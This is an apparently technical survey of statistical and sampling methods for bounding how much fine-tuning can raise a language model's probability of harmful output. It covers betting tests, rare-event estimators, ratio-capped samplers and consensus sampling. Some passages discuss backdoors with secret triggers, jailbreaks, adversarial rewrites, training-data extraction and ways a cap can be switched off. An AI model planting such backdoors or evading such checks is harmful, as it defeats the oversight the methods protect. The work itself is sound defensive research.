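For rare, severe harms, the evaluator needs a limit on the ratio of the two models' rates of harmful answers. This takes more samples because the limit depends on the base model's rate, which is also uncertain. If the two rates are equal, ruling out a rise by a factor of r takes about 12.4/(ln r)² harmful answers from each model, which is 26 for a doubling and about 1,360 for a 10% rise. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, collecting 26 harmful answers takes roughly 260,000 answers from each model.

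### Pairing answers and testing many prompts

When estimating an average over many prompts, it often helps to give both models the same prompts. Suppose one prompt in ten gets a harmful answer 90% of the time from either model, and the rest never do. If each model gets separate prompts, much of the noise comes from one model getting more of the dangerous prompts by chance. Using the same prompts removes that noise and cuts the required number of answers about ninefold. It helps very little when harm is rare on every prompt, because the two models then almost never both give a harmful answer to the same prompt.

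The sample must also include many prompts. Ten thousand answers to ten prompts give precise rates for those ten, but only a rough estimate of the average over all prompts.

A developer who tests 1,000 prompts separately, each at 95% confidence, could wrongly pass about 50 of them if the tuned model were worse on all of them by exactly the margin. To be 95% confident that every reported pass is correct, the developer can allow an error probability of only 0.05/1,000 per prompt. When none of n samples from one model is harmful, this stricter standard raises the upper limit on that model's probability of harmful output from 3/n to 9.9/n.

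No correction is needed if the certificate requires all 1,000 prompts to pass. If the tuned model is worse on any prompt, a false certificate requires that prompt to pass wrongly, which happens at most 5% of the time. But passing every prompt takes many more samples. If the two models are equally safe on all 1,000 prompts, an 80% chance of passing them all requires about 4.3 times as many answers per prompt as a test of one prompt alone, or about 530,000 from each model at the rates above.

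Bounding the average probability of a harmful output across prompts takes far fewer samples than bounding it for every prompt, but the guarantee is much weaker. Getting one harmless answer to each of three million random prompts limits the average to one in a million, but one prompt in every million could still get a harmful answer every time.

### Tests that allow early stopping

Checking a standard test repeatedly and stopping at the first favourable result makes errors more likely. A betting test avoids this problem. The evaluator starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and gives each new prompt to both models. The capital is multiplied by 1.8 if only the tuned model's answer is harmful, by 0.2 if only the base model's answer is harmful, and by 1 otherwise. When the harmful rates are equal, the gain and the loss are equally likely, so the average factor is 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance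 that the capital ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, so the evaluator can check after every prompt and report a difference as soon as the capital reaches 20.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use a neural network φ to choose the bets. It learns from earlier batches only, and each new prompt multiplies the capital by

[1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / e^ε

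Here b and b′ are scores between 0 and 1 for the base and tuned models' answers, such as toxicity scores, and ε is the tolerated change. The distance between the models is the largest average of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any allowed network φ can reach. If this distance is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is no more than e^ε, so the capital does not grow on average.

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three chat models by fine-tuning and saved ten checkpoints of each. With up to 2,000 samples, the test with ε = 0 detected even the least changed Llama3-8B-Instruct checkpoints almost 80% of the time. When they compared each of the three models with itself, false alarms stayed below 5%.

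Richter and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama3 on five sets of unrelated tasks. They set ε to the shift that different sampling settings cause, and the test flagged all five versions in every run of 4,000 samples. The version trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes was the most toxic, more so than a model deliberately trained to refuse less. They warn that the test can miss isolated changes such as backdoors, which ordinary prompts don't trigger.

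This audit raises an alarm when behaviour changes in either direction, and silence does not prove that nothing changed. A guarantee requires betting against the claim that the tuned model is worse. For each prompt, let d be 1 if only the tuned model's answer is harmful, −1 if only the base model's is, and 0 otherwise. The capital is multiplied by

1 + λ(δ − d)

where λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. If fine-tuning raised the harmful rate by δ or more, d averages at least δ and the capital does not grow on average. Reaching 20 therefore shows with 95% confidence that the rise is below δ. With both rates and the margin at 1 in 10,000 and λ = 0.41, this takes about 133,000 prompts on average, close to the fixed design. If neither model ever answers harmfully, it takes about 73,000.

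### Testing whether anything changed

With ε = 0, Richter and colleagues' test becomes an earlier method, Deep Anytime-Valid Testing. They report that its developers found it competitive with two other sequential tests, E-C2ST and Seq-IT. All these tests are practical for language models only because they compare a summary of each answer, such as a toxicity score. If the summary is only "harmful" or "harmless", the distance between two models depends only on the difference between their rates of harmful answers. With other scores, two models can match exactly and still differ in harms that the score does not measure.

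Agarwal and colleagues' test showed that using samples alone to check whether two models' full output distributions are equal would take an impossibly large number of answers. An evaluator with access to both models' probabilities can instead estimate the total variation distance between the models from about 15,000 samples, as was done for a network and its automaton. For every D, the probability of harm can rise by at most this distance, but when answers are long, even harmless fine-tuning can push the distance close to 1.

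Parekh's audit of internal states detected small amounts of harmful medical data and gave no signal after training on a harmless legal persona or random tokens. This makes the audit useful as a warning, but its score does not bound the rate of harmful outputs.

### Reweighting one model's answers

Importance sampling uses answers from one model to estimate the harmful rate of another. To estimate M1(D) from the base model's answers, count each harmful answer w as M1(w)/M0(w) answers instead of one:

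M1(D) = average of [M1(w)/M0(w)] · 1[w ∈ D] over answers w drawn from M0

The term 1[w ∈ D] is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a safe one. In the earlier example with three outputs, the base model gives harmful outputs A and B with probabilities 0.02 and 0.08, and the tuned model gives them with probabilities 0.03 and 0.01. Among 1,000 outputs from the base model, we expect 20 A's with weight 1.5 and 80 B's with weight 0.125. The estimate is then (30 + 10)/1,000 = 0.04, which is the tuned model's true rate of harmful outputs.

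We now add a harmful output C, which the base model gives once in a million times and the tuned model gives 10% of the time, with the safe output making up the difference. The tuned model's harmful rate is now 0.14, against 0.10 for the base model. In 99% of batches of 10,000 base-model answers, C never appears. The estimate is still about 0.04, with an apparent standard error of only 0.002, so the tuned model looks much safer than the base model. In the remaining batches, C appears with a weight of 100,000 and the estimate jumps above 10, which is impossible for a probability. The estimates average to the correct value of 0.14, although almost all of them are far from it.

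Drawing from both models fixes this. If a fair coin decides which model writes each answer, an answer has probability ½M0(w) + ½M1(w), and its weight for M1 can't exceed 2. The evaluator can also estimate the change in harm directly, by averaging

[M1(w) − M0(w)] / [½M0(w) + ½M1(w)] · 1[w ∈ D]

This number always lies between −2 and 2, and it is positive only for harmful answers that became more likely. If none of N sampled answers has a positive value, then with 95% confidence such answers make up at most 3/N of the mixture. Each contributes at most 2, so the total probability of harmful answers rose by at most 6/N.

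For an exact copy of the base model, the method would need about 60,000 answers in total to prove a margin of 1 in 10,000, while the standard test would need 248,000. The deterministic search could not certify an exact copy. The advantage shrinks for long answers, because small changes per token compound until most values are close to −2 or 2. The method also requires both models' token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

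### Estimating very rare harm

For rare harm, researchers usually draw answers from a third model, the proposal, which they have deliberately made more harmful. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into two parts. For N samples, the variance relative to the square of the true probability is

(1/N) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

where r is the share of the proposal's answers that are harmful, and χ² measures how unevenly the proposal amplifies different harmful answers. If r = 0.5 and χ² = 0, then 100 samples give a typical error of 10%, however rare the harm is in the original model. If χ² = 1,000, the same accuracy takes about 200,000 samples. Long answers can have huge weights, because small differences per token compound. A small batch usually misses the answers with the largest weights, so it cannot reveal that χ² is large.

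In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) build the proposal distribution by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal activations. Of 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% harmfully when it always chose the most likely token. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Their estimates match ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples can be enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. They also report estimates as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², far too low to check with 10,000 ordinary samples.

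Yang and colleagues trained the proposal's weights instead and tested the method on more than 300 events with known probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. For events in which particular tokens appear, with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the error at the 95th percentile averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of 16). Estimates this accurate can distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a billion, but they can't detect a doubling after fine-tuning.

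Sequential Monte Carlo extends many unfinished answers at once and gives more samples to those that seem likely to lead to the target behaviour. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) train "twist functions" to predict which unfinished answers these are. They also derive upper and lower bounds for checking accuracy, but these bounds hold on average over runs and can fail in a single run.

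*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare outputs without training a predictor. The method groups unfinished answers by the model's internal state, copies those in sparse groups and drops some in crowded ones. It adjusts the answers' weights to keep each group's total probability unchanged, so the estimate is correct on average. The table below gives results for toxic stories from a small model, with 14,336 samples per run. The last row is calculated from the reference probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵.

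| Method | Mean estimate | Standard deviation | Runs that gave zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble, one of the best versions | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9% |
| Steered proposal (Angell and colleagues) | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.72 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.9% |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.31 × 10⁻⁵ | 12.5% |
| Ordinary sampling | 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.94 × 10⁻⁵ | 84% |

The steered and twisted methods found toxic stories far more often than ordinary sampling would, but their estimates varied more. Even the weighted ensemble's standard deviation is larger than the probability it estimates. The reference value comes from only 13 toxic stories in about a million, which gives a 95% interval from 0.7 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. We can therefore conclude little from the differences between the mean estimates.

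Weighted ensembles have a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes. On another story prompt, Liu and colleagues widened the target after sampling, which raised its true probability to 2.89 × 10⁻⁴. With the old samples, the steered and twisted methods gave estimates about 60% too low, while the best weighted ensembles came within about 2% of the true value.

Other methods explore outputs by making small random changes. *Iterative Unalignment* reports that the method in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) found no examples of events with a probability below about 10⁻⁵. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies adaptive multilevel splitting to the model's activations instead of its text. This technique approaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones.

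None of these methods gives an upper limit with a stated confidence from a finite sample. A lower limit is easier to get. If an estimate is never negative and is correct on average, it exceeds 20 times the true value at most 5% of the time, so dividing it by 20 gives a lower limit with 95% confidence. That can help with the base model, but showing that fine-tuning did not raise the probability also requires an upper limit for the tuned model.

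### When the prompt is random too

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests ways to estimate how often a random prompt makes a particular token the model's top choice. The tests used transformers with one, two and four layers and target probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method had 65,536 model calls, while the reference values came from 4.3 billion. Importance sampling over prompts did best. Extrapolating from the model's activations did worse but beat ordinary sampling, and it can work without finding any prompt that produces the token. Both methods give only estimates, and Wu and Hilton adjusted these with a correction fitted to known probabilities, which a developer trying to estimate an unknown rate would not have.

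Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. They measure the probability p that each test prompt produces a harmful output. They assume that, for the worst prompt in a set, −ln(−ln p) rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has p = 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. Then −ln p falls by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, and the forecast p for the worst of 100,000 is about 0.017.

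When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast misuse risk across 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. But across their tests of the worst prompt's risk, 34% of forecasts were too low, so a forecast cannot serve as an upper limit.

The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only a model's responses. It keeps the worst 10% of a set of random prompts, creates variations of them, and repeats until enough responses cross a threshold. It then multiplies the shares from each round to get the overall probability. With 3,700 queries, the paper estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort writes at least 20,000 tokens for 0.034% of its prompts, compared with 1.3% for GPT-5.4. These figures measure excessive length rather than harm, and they too are estimates without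 a guaranteed limit. For open models, changing the prompt distribution changed some results by up to two orders of magnitude.

### Certificates over a distribution of prompts

Certifying a whole distribution of prompts requires a valid verdict on each prompt in a random sample. Wadhwa and colleagues get the verdicts from their deterministic search and use a binomial interval to bound the share of risky prompts. For every model and task they tested, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in their distribution were risky, with 95% confidence. They also cite sampling-based statistical certificates for bias, multi-turn conversations and agents' choice of tools.

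The same design works for comparing two models. Suppose an evaluator draws 300 prompts at random and tests whether the probability of harmful output rises by more than the margin on each, counting undecided cases as failures. If all 300 pass and the verdicts are certain, then with 95% confidence at least 99% of prompts in the distribution meet the requirement. If 290 pass, the figure is about 94%. If the verdicts come from sampling and a prompt that should fail may pass 5% of the time, the figure for 300 passes is still about 98.9%.

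Such a certificate limits how many prompts are bad but not how bad they are, and an attacker can search for the bad ones. Small changes in wording may be enough to find one. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless-looking rewrites of each request. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the worst rewrite raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful output from about one in a million to 0.19.

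Ordinary users will also run into the exceptions eventually. If a share f of prompts is worse than some threshold, the chance that at least one of n random prompts is among them is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With f = 1%, that is 63% after 100 prompts. Angell and colleagues used this formula to predict the worst case among 70% of their rewrites from the other 30%, and the predictions were close. But they split the rewrites at random, so versions of the same request probably ended up in both groups. Predicting the risk of new requests would be harder.

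## Can generation be arranged so that the guarantee holds automatically?

A developer can get the guarantee without analysing the tuned model, M1, by changing how the software samples answers. The software calculates how many times more likely each answer is under M1 than under a trusted model, and withholds the answer if that ratio is too high. The guarantee covers the answers users receive, not M1 itself. It holds for every possible D, but like any ratio bound on all outputs, it also limits useful changes, and for long answers the system can end up refusing almost everything.

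### Choosing the best of n answers

The simplest case is best-of-n selection, in which the base model, rather than a tuned model, writes n independent answers to a prompt and a scoring program picks one. The scorer could be a model trained on users' preferences, or it could be M1, picking the answer to which it assigns the highest probability.

Even a malicious scorer cannot make any set of outputs E more than n times as likely. The chosen answer can be in E only if at least one of the n answers is, so

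P(chosen answer is in E) ≤ 1 − (1 − M0(E))ⁿ ≤ n·M0(E)

The second inequality holds because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the base model's harmful probability is 0.001 and n is 16, the harmful probability after selection is at most 0.0159. It reaches this maximum if the scorer always prefers harmful answers.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses the same expression, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, for single outputs. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds several divergences. For n = 16, the KL divergence is at most ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.84. The maximum divergence is at most ln 16, or about 2.77, which is equivalent to the 16-fold cap.

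Best-of-n can only pick answers that the base model already gives fairly often. If the right answer has a probability of one in a million, finding it takes about a million draws, and with that many draws the cap on harm is useless.

### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, developed a more flexible cap to stop models from reproducing copyrighted works. They compare a model p with a "safe" model that never had access to the work in question. The model p is k-near access-free if, for every work, every prompt x and every output y,

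p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe(y | x)

This is a ratio bound with the constant 2ᵏ, so it also holds for any set of outputs E: p(E | x) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe(E | x). Suppose E contains every text substantially similar to a certain novel. The safe model could produce such a text only by accident, so p rarely produces one either.

Training a separate safe model for every work would cost too much. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data in two and train a model on each half, q₁ and q₂. If each work appears in only one half, at least one of the models has never seen it. They combine the two models in one of two ways:

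- The minimum: p(y) = min(q₁(y), q₂(y)) / Z
- The geometric mean: p(y) = √(q₁(y)·q₂(y)) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerators over all outputs, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. When the numerator is the smaller of q₁(y) and q₂(y), p(y) is at most q₁(y)/Z and at most q₂(y)/Z, so k is log₂(1/Z). In this case, Z equals 1 minus the total variation distance between the two models.

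Suppose two models each output a different memorised poem half the time and otherwise behave identically. For each poem, the minimum of the two probabilities is zero because one of the models never produces it, so the combined model never produces it either. The remaining numerators sum to 1/2, so k = 1 and no output is more than twice as likely as under either original model.

The geometric mean limits only the KL divergence, so it limits the probability of a particular event only if the log ratio is rarely far from its average.

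Nobody can compute Z for long texts, so Vyas and colleagues also propose rejection sampling. The software draws an answer from any model p and accepts it with probability

min(1, 2ᵏ · q(y | x) / p(y | x))

where q is whichever safe model gives y the lowest probability. If the software rejects the answer, it draws another. If it accepts a share ν of draws, the final ratio is at most 2ᵏ/ν.

### Using the base model as the safe model

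The same sampler works for fine-tuning, with M1 as p and M0 as the safe model. One change makes the guarantee stricter. When the software rejects an answer, it returns a fixed refusal message instead of drawing again. Writing C for 2ᵏ, a user then receives any other output w with probability

M1(w) · min(1, C·M0(w)/M1(w)) = min(M1(w), C·M0(w))

With C = 1, this is never more than M0(w). The stringwise comparison therefore holds for every prompt and every D that does not contain the refusal message. No algorithm can always decide that comparison even for finite-state models, but here it takes only one extra calculation per answer. In the earlier example with three outputs, the result is:

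| Output | Base model (M0) | Tuned model (M1) | Sampler with C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output A | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Harmful output B | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Safe output | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Fixed refusal | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

The total probability of harmful outputs is 0.03, lower than in either model. If the software drew another output instead of refusing, it would in effect divide the first three probabilities by 0.93. The probability of output A would then rise to 0.0215, and the stringwise comparison would narrowly fail.

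With C = 1, the refusal rate equals the total variation distance between the models, which is small here but grows with the length of the answer. Suppose both models choose between two equally good words at each step. M0 picks the first word 60% of the time, and M1 picks it 40% of the time. The sampler refuses 20% of one-word answers, more than 87% of 100-word answers and more than 99.99% of 500-word answers, even though the fine-tuning made no important difference to the answers.

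A larger C reduces refusals, and copyright protection still works when C is enormous. In an experiment with small images, Vyas and colleagues blocked copies of two training images while rejecting only 3.5% of draws. Their bound on the ratio was about 2⁵⁰¹. By their rough estimate, a safe model would produce an exact copy with a probability of about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, so multiplying that probability by the bound still gives a negligible number. Harmful answers are much more common. If the base model gives one with probability 0.004, any C above 250 would allow the sampler to give a harmful answer every time.

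Capping each token separately avoids rejecting whole answers, but the caps multiply over the length of the answer. For language models with 350 million parameters, Vyas and colleagues measured an average k of 0.228 bits per token with the minimum. At that average, the cap for a 100-token answer is a factor of about 7 million.

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) combines a small model trained only on openly licensed text with a larger, riskier one by taking a weighted geometric mean of their probabilities at each token. It sets a budget for how far the whole answer can diverge from the small model and carries over whatever easy tokens leave unused. With Llama 3.1 70B as the risky model, this removed at least 75% of the measurable excess copying. In generated biographies, 53% of factual claims were supported, compared with 9% for the small model alone. Generation took about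 1.1 times as long. The main version limits KL divergence, and a second version gives a worst-case guarantee. Even the smallest budget tested, 0.1 per token over 200 tokens, would allow a worst-case increase in an output's probability, relative to the small model, by a factor of at least a million.

The cap also limits new skills. With C = 250, if fine-tuning raised the probability of a correct answer from one in a million to one in two, the cap would reduce it to at most one in 4,000.

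### Choosing the cap from data

The probability of harm may rise very little in practice, even under a cap that allows a large increase in theory. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) choose the cap using labelled answers from the safe model. They raise the cap step by step, reweight the labelled answers to estimate how often the capped model would cause harm, and stop before the estimate exceeds a chosen tolerance α. The cap also prevents the huge weights that made importance sampling fail in the earlier example.

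The estimate includes one imaginary harmful answer to allow for bad luck. With 1,000 labelled answers, all harmless, the lowest tolerance α that the method can certify is therefore about 0.001. For the same reason, α has to be somewhat higher than the safe model's observed rate of harmful answers, so the guarantee allows a rate somewhat above that one.

The theorem limits the average harm over prompts and random draws of the labelled data, with an extra term for how much the chosen cap depends on any one labelled answer. It does not limit the harm for each individual prompt. The exact weights require too much computation, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them. In a test on designing artificial sequences that resemble biological molecules, more than 80% of an uncontrolled model's proposals soon broke the constraints, while the capped versions kept violations under control.

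### A version for fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning on a small dataset often makes a model memorise particular tokens, and this weakens the ordinary minimum. Segal, Elovici and Shabtai (2026), in *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*, give an example with ten possible tokens. Model p has memorised one of them, while model q gives all ten the same probability:

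| Token | p | q | Minimum of probabilities | Minimum of relative probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised token | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Each of the nine others | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The memorised token takes probability from the other tokens in p, so the two models overlap very little. Dividing by this overlap raises the memorised token's probability to 0.53. A relative probability is a token's probability divided by the geometric mean of all the token probabilities in the same model. Dividing by the geometric mean largely undoes the spike's effect on the other tokens, and taking the minimum then gives the memorised token a probability of only 0.15.

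Segal and colleagues fine-tune two models on separate halves of the data. For each model, they keep the relative probabilities of the ten tokens whose probabilities differ most importantly from the base model's, and replace the rest with the base model's. They then take the minimum across the two models. On a dataset of mathematics abstracts, the 99th percentile of k was 11.6 with the ordinary minimum, 0.98 with relative probabilities, and 0.004 when they also replaced the remaining tokens' values.

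These figures use natural logarithms, so 11.6 allows a factor of about 109,000 for a single token. The two smaller figures limit relative probabilities, so they can't be compared directly with the first. A limit on the actual ratio also requires multiplying by the ratio of the two geometric means, which Segal and colleagues expect to be small for most prompts. Even if that ratio is exactly 1, a k of 0.004 per token allows a factor of 7.4 over 500 tokens.

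The method lost little accuracy in the tests. It predicted the next token correctly 50% of the time on mathematics abstracts, 39% on stories and 72% on code, compared with 47%, 37% and 67% for a single model fine-tuned on half the data. An attacker who knew people's names could extract complete ten-digit ID numbers from the unprotected model 73% of the time. The ordinary minimum reduced this to 15%, and the full method reduced it to less than 0.1%.

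Taking the minimum of two models fine-tuned on separate halves of the data protects secrets that appear in only one half, but it does not guarantee that refusals survive. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, so both models could comply with harmful requests, and their minimum may too. To guarantee against that, one of the two models would have to be the base model, which would again limit what fine-tuning can add.

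### Keeping a model to one subject

All the caps so far depend on the prompt. If a jailbreak makes the base model harmful, the sampler can be harmful too. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, avoid this by using a reference model that never sees the prompt. They train a small "guide" model G only on texts about the intended subject, such as medicine. Their method, VALID, works as follows:

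1. The main model L writes an answer y of N tokens to the prompt x.
2. The software accepts it if log₂(L(y | x)/G(y)) ≤ kN.
3. Otherwise the software tries again, up to T times in total, and then declines to answer.

On any one try, the software can return y only if L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN)·G(y), so the chance of returning it is no higher than that. Adding up T tries gives

P(answer is y | x) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y)

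The right-hand side does not contain x, so the bound holds for every prompt, including jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet.

Emde and colleagues tested this on medical questions, with Llama-3-8B as the main model and a guide with 184 million parameters. They took out-of-domain answers from a general question-answering dataset. When the threshold was set to reject 10% of proper medical answers, the bound for 99% of the out-of-domain answers was at least a million times lower than Llama's own probability of giving that answer to its original question. For each of those question-answer pairs, the protected model is therefore provably less likely than the unprotected one to give that exact answer.

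Stricter limits led to more refusals. Limiting every out-of-domain answer in the test set to a probability of 10⁻⁵ meant rejecting 15% of proper medical answers. Emde and colleagues also scored the system on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, counting a question only if the model got it right and the filter accepted the correct written answer:

| Limit on each listed out-of-domain answer | PubMedQA score |
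|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

The limit applies to each answer separately, so it does not usefully limit the total probability of all out-of-domain answers. For a million answers with a limit of 10⁻⁵ each, the limits add up to 10, but a probability can never exceed 1 anyway.

The guide is also better at detecting a text's subject than at detecting harm. It may give similar probabilities to a correct dose and a lethal one. Because its input doesn't include the question, it can also accept a reply that would only suit a different question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that replies "Once a year" when someone asks how often to shower.

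### Consensus sampling

If a developer has several models but does not know which are safe, consensus sampling can limit the harm from the unsafe ones. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume that at least s of k models are safe, where k now stands for a number of models and not a number of bits. The procedure has up to R rounds:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an answer y from it.
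2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. Accept y with probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these, divided by the average of all k.

If no round produces an accepted answer, the system abstains.

The proof starts from the chance of drawing y in one round, which is the average of the k models' probabilities for y. Multiplying by the acceptance probability cancels that average and leaves g(y), the average of the s smallest probabilities. Over R rounds, the chance of returning y is therefore at most R·g(y). For each y, g(y) is no higher than the average probability under any s models, including the s models that are safest overall. Summing over all harmful outputs shows that the probability of returning a harmful output is at most R times the average harmful probability of the s safest models.

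Suppose there are three models, of which two are safe, so k = 3 and s = 2:

| Output | Safe model 1 | Safe model 2 | Unsafe model | Average of the two smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answer A | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Safe answer B | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.195 |
| Harmful answer | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

Picking a model at random would give the harmful answer 31% of the time. One round of consensus sampling gives it 1% of the time, but abstains 64.5% of the time because the last column sums to 0.355. If that sum is Z, the probability of abstaining after R rounds is (1 − Z)ᴿ. With five rounds, the system abstains 11% of the time and gives the harmful answer 2.5% of the time, within the guaranteed limit of 5 × 0.01 = 5%.

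When M0 and M1 are the only models, s = 1 and there is one round, the procedure outputs each w with probability min(M0(w), M1(w)), just as the earlier sampler does with C = 1. With R rounds instead of one, the harmful probability is at most R·M0(D). With a larger s, the guarantee is relative to an average over the safest models rather than to M0 in particular.

Consensus sampling can stop a backdoor that ordinary tests would miss. If fine-tuning teaches M1 to write malicious code after a secret trigger, M0 still gives that code a low probability, so the sampler nearly always blocks it. Jailbreaks are harder to stop because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, the same jailbreak often works on many models.

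### When the models rarely agree

The system will often abstain unless the safe models assign similar probabilities to the same answers. To answer most of the time, it needs about 1/Z rounds, and the upper limit on harm rises with each round. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, and the overlap can shrink exponentially with the length of the response. They expect the method to work better for yes-or-no decisions and tightly specified answers, such as chemical formulas.

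Their image experiment had much more overlap because two of the three sources were the same unaltered image model. The third hid a credit card number in each image. Over 30 prompts, the system never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four rounds. The outputs of two independently trained models would overlap less.

Decoding settings can remove all overlap between the reference distributions. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) applies a related rule to individual tokens, to stop traits from passing between models through training data. In tests on K2.6 with animal names, the system abstained inside or just after the name, where its two reference distributions had no continuation in common. The provider's sampling settings had already removed the unlikely tokens that the two might have shared.

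*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a "reliable" version that never abstains. If all R rounds fail, it goes back to the rejected answers and shortlists those with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each of these, it adds up the k − s largest probabilities that any models give it, and returns the answer with the highest sum. The limit on harm becomes

R · (average harmful probability of the safe models) + (1 − Z)ᴿ · ρ

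where ρ is the probability that this last step returns a harmful answer. The paper treats the second term as negligible, but with Z = 0.001 and ten rounds, (1 − Z)ᴿ is 0.99, so the last step decides nearly every answer. In the three-model example with five rounds, the limit rises from 5% to as much as 16%. If the software has rejected safe answer A once and the harmful answer four times, the last step returns the harmful one, because the unsafe model gives it 0.90 and no model gives A more than 0.70. For a system that has to be safe, abstaining is the better choice.

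### Many questions instead of one

All these guarantees apply to one answer at a time, and they weaken when a user asks many questions. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) proves that a model can be near access-free with an arbitrarily small k and still let a user reconstruct its entire training set. For example, suppose the safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin flip. Another model, asked for a particular bit of a secret file, gives the correct bit with probability 0.536. No answer is more than 1.072 times as likely as under the safe model, so k is only 0.1. A user who asks the same question about 1,000 times and takes the majority answer gets the bit right about 99% of the time, and can repeat this for each remaining bit.

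The ratios multiply in the same way for harmful conversations. If each answer can be 1.1 times as likely as under the base model, a particular series of 100 answers can be almost 14,000 times as likely. With C = 1 and a fixed refusal, the ratio for any series of actual answers is at most 1, but the pattern of refusals can still reveal information about M1. For consensus sampling, Kalai and colleagues limit this leakage to log₂(R + 1) bits per answer.

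Cohen also shows that a cap that varies with the prompt may give no protection. With the minimum, k depends on how much the two models overlap on that prompt. Cohen constructs a training method for which the combined model, given only a description of a book's ideas, reproduces the book word for word. The theorem still holds, but its limit on such prompts is too loose to rule out the copying. When Cohen adapted the construction to a rejection sampler with a fixed threshold, the sampler sometimes never finished. Fixing C and refusing after one failed draw avoids both problems.

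Cohen reviews earlier criticisms, including an attack called VA3 that repeatedly queries a protected image model until it produces a copy. Cohen considers the attack good but not conclusive evidence against the rejection sampler, because the tests used a modified version of the sampler. Legal scholars object that copying a work is still infringement even if the copier would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. A similar objection applies to harm, since a dangerous answer is just as harmful even if the base model might have given it too.

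### Who controls the sampler

A company that runs M1 on its own servers can enforce the cap for every user. To do this, it has to keep M0 available and calculate both models' probabilities for each answer. With samplers that evaluate whole answers, it also has to generate the full answer before showing any of it, so users can't watch the text appear.

The guarantee holds only while the sampling software applies the cap. Anyone who obtains M1's weights can run the model without it, and every harmful output then has its original probability under M1. An employee could also switch the cap off, or raise it after complaints about too many refusals. For a model with public weights, a guarantee has to come from limits on the weights or on the training.

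## Can training be restricted so that the guarantee holds?

In principle, training can be restricted so that the guarantee holds. If training penalised every departure from the base model and optimised perfectly, no output with a below-average reward would become more likely. Real training only approximates this, so it gives no such guarantee. Researchers have also certified regions of weight space in which every update is safe, but only for classifiers, not for the output probabilities of a language model.

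### The KL penalty

Many chat models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer trains a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the language model to write answers with a high predicted reward. To stop the language model from drifting too far, most RLHF software subtracts a penalty based on the KL divergence from a reference model, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). If the reference is M0, the divergence for one prompt is

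KL(M1‖M0) = Σ M1(y) · ln(M1(y)/M0(y))

summed over all outputs y. This is the average log ratio over the tuned model's answers, measured in nats. In the earlier example with three outputs, it is 0.053 nats.

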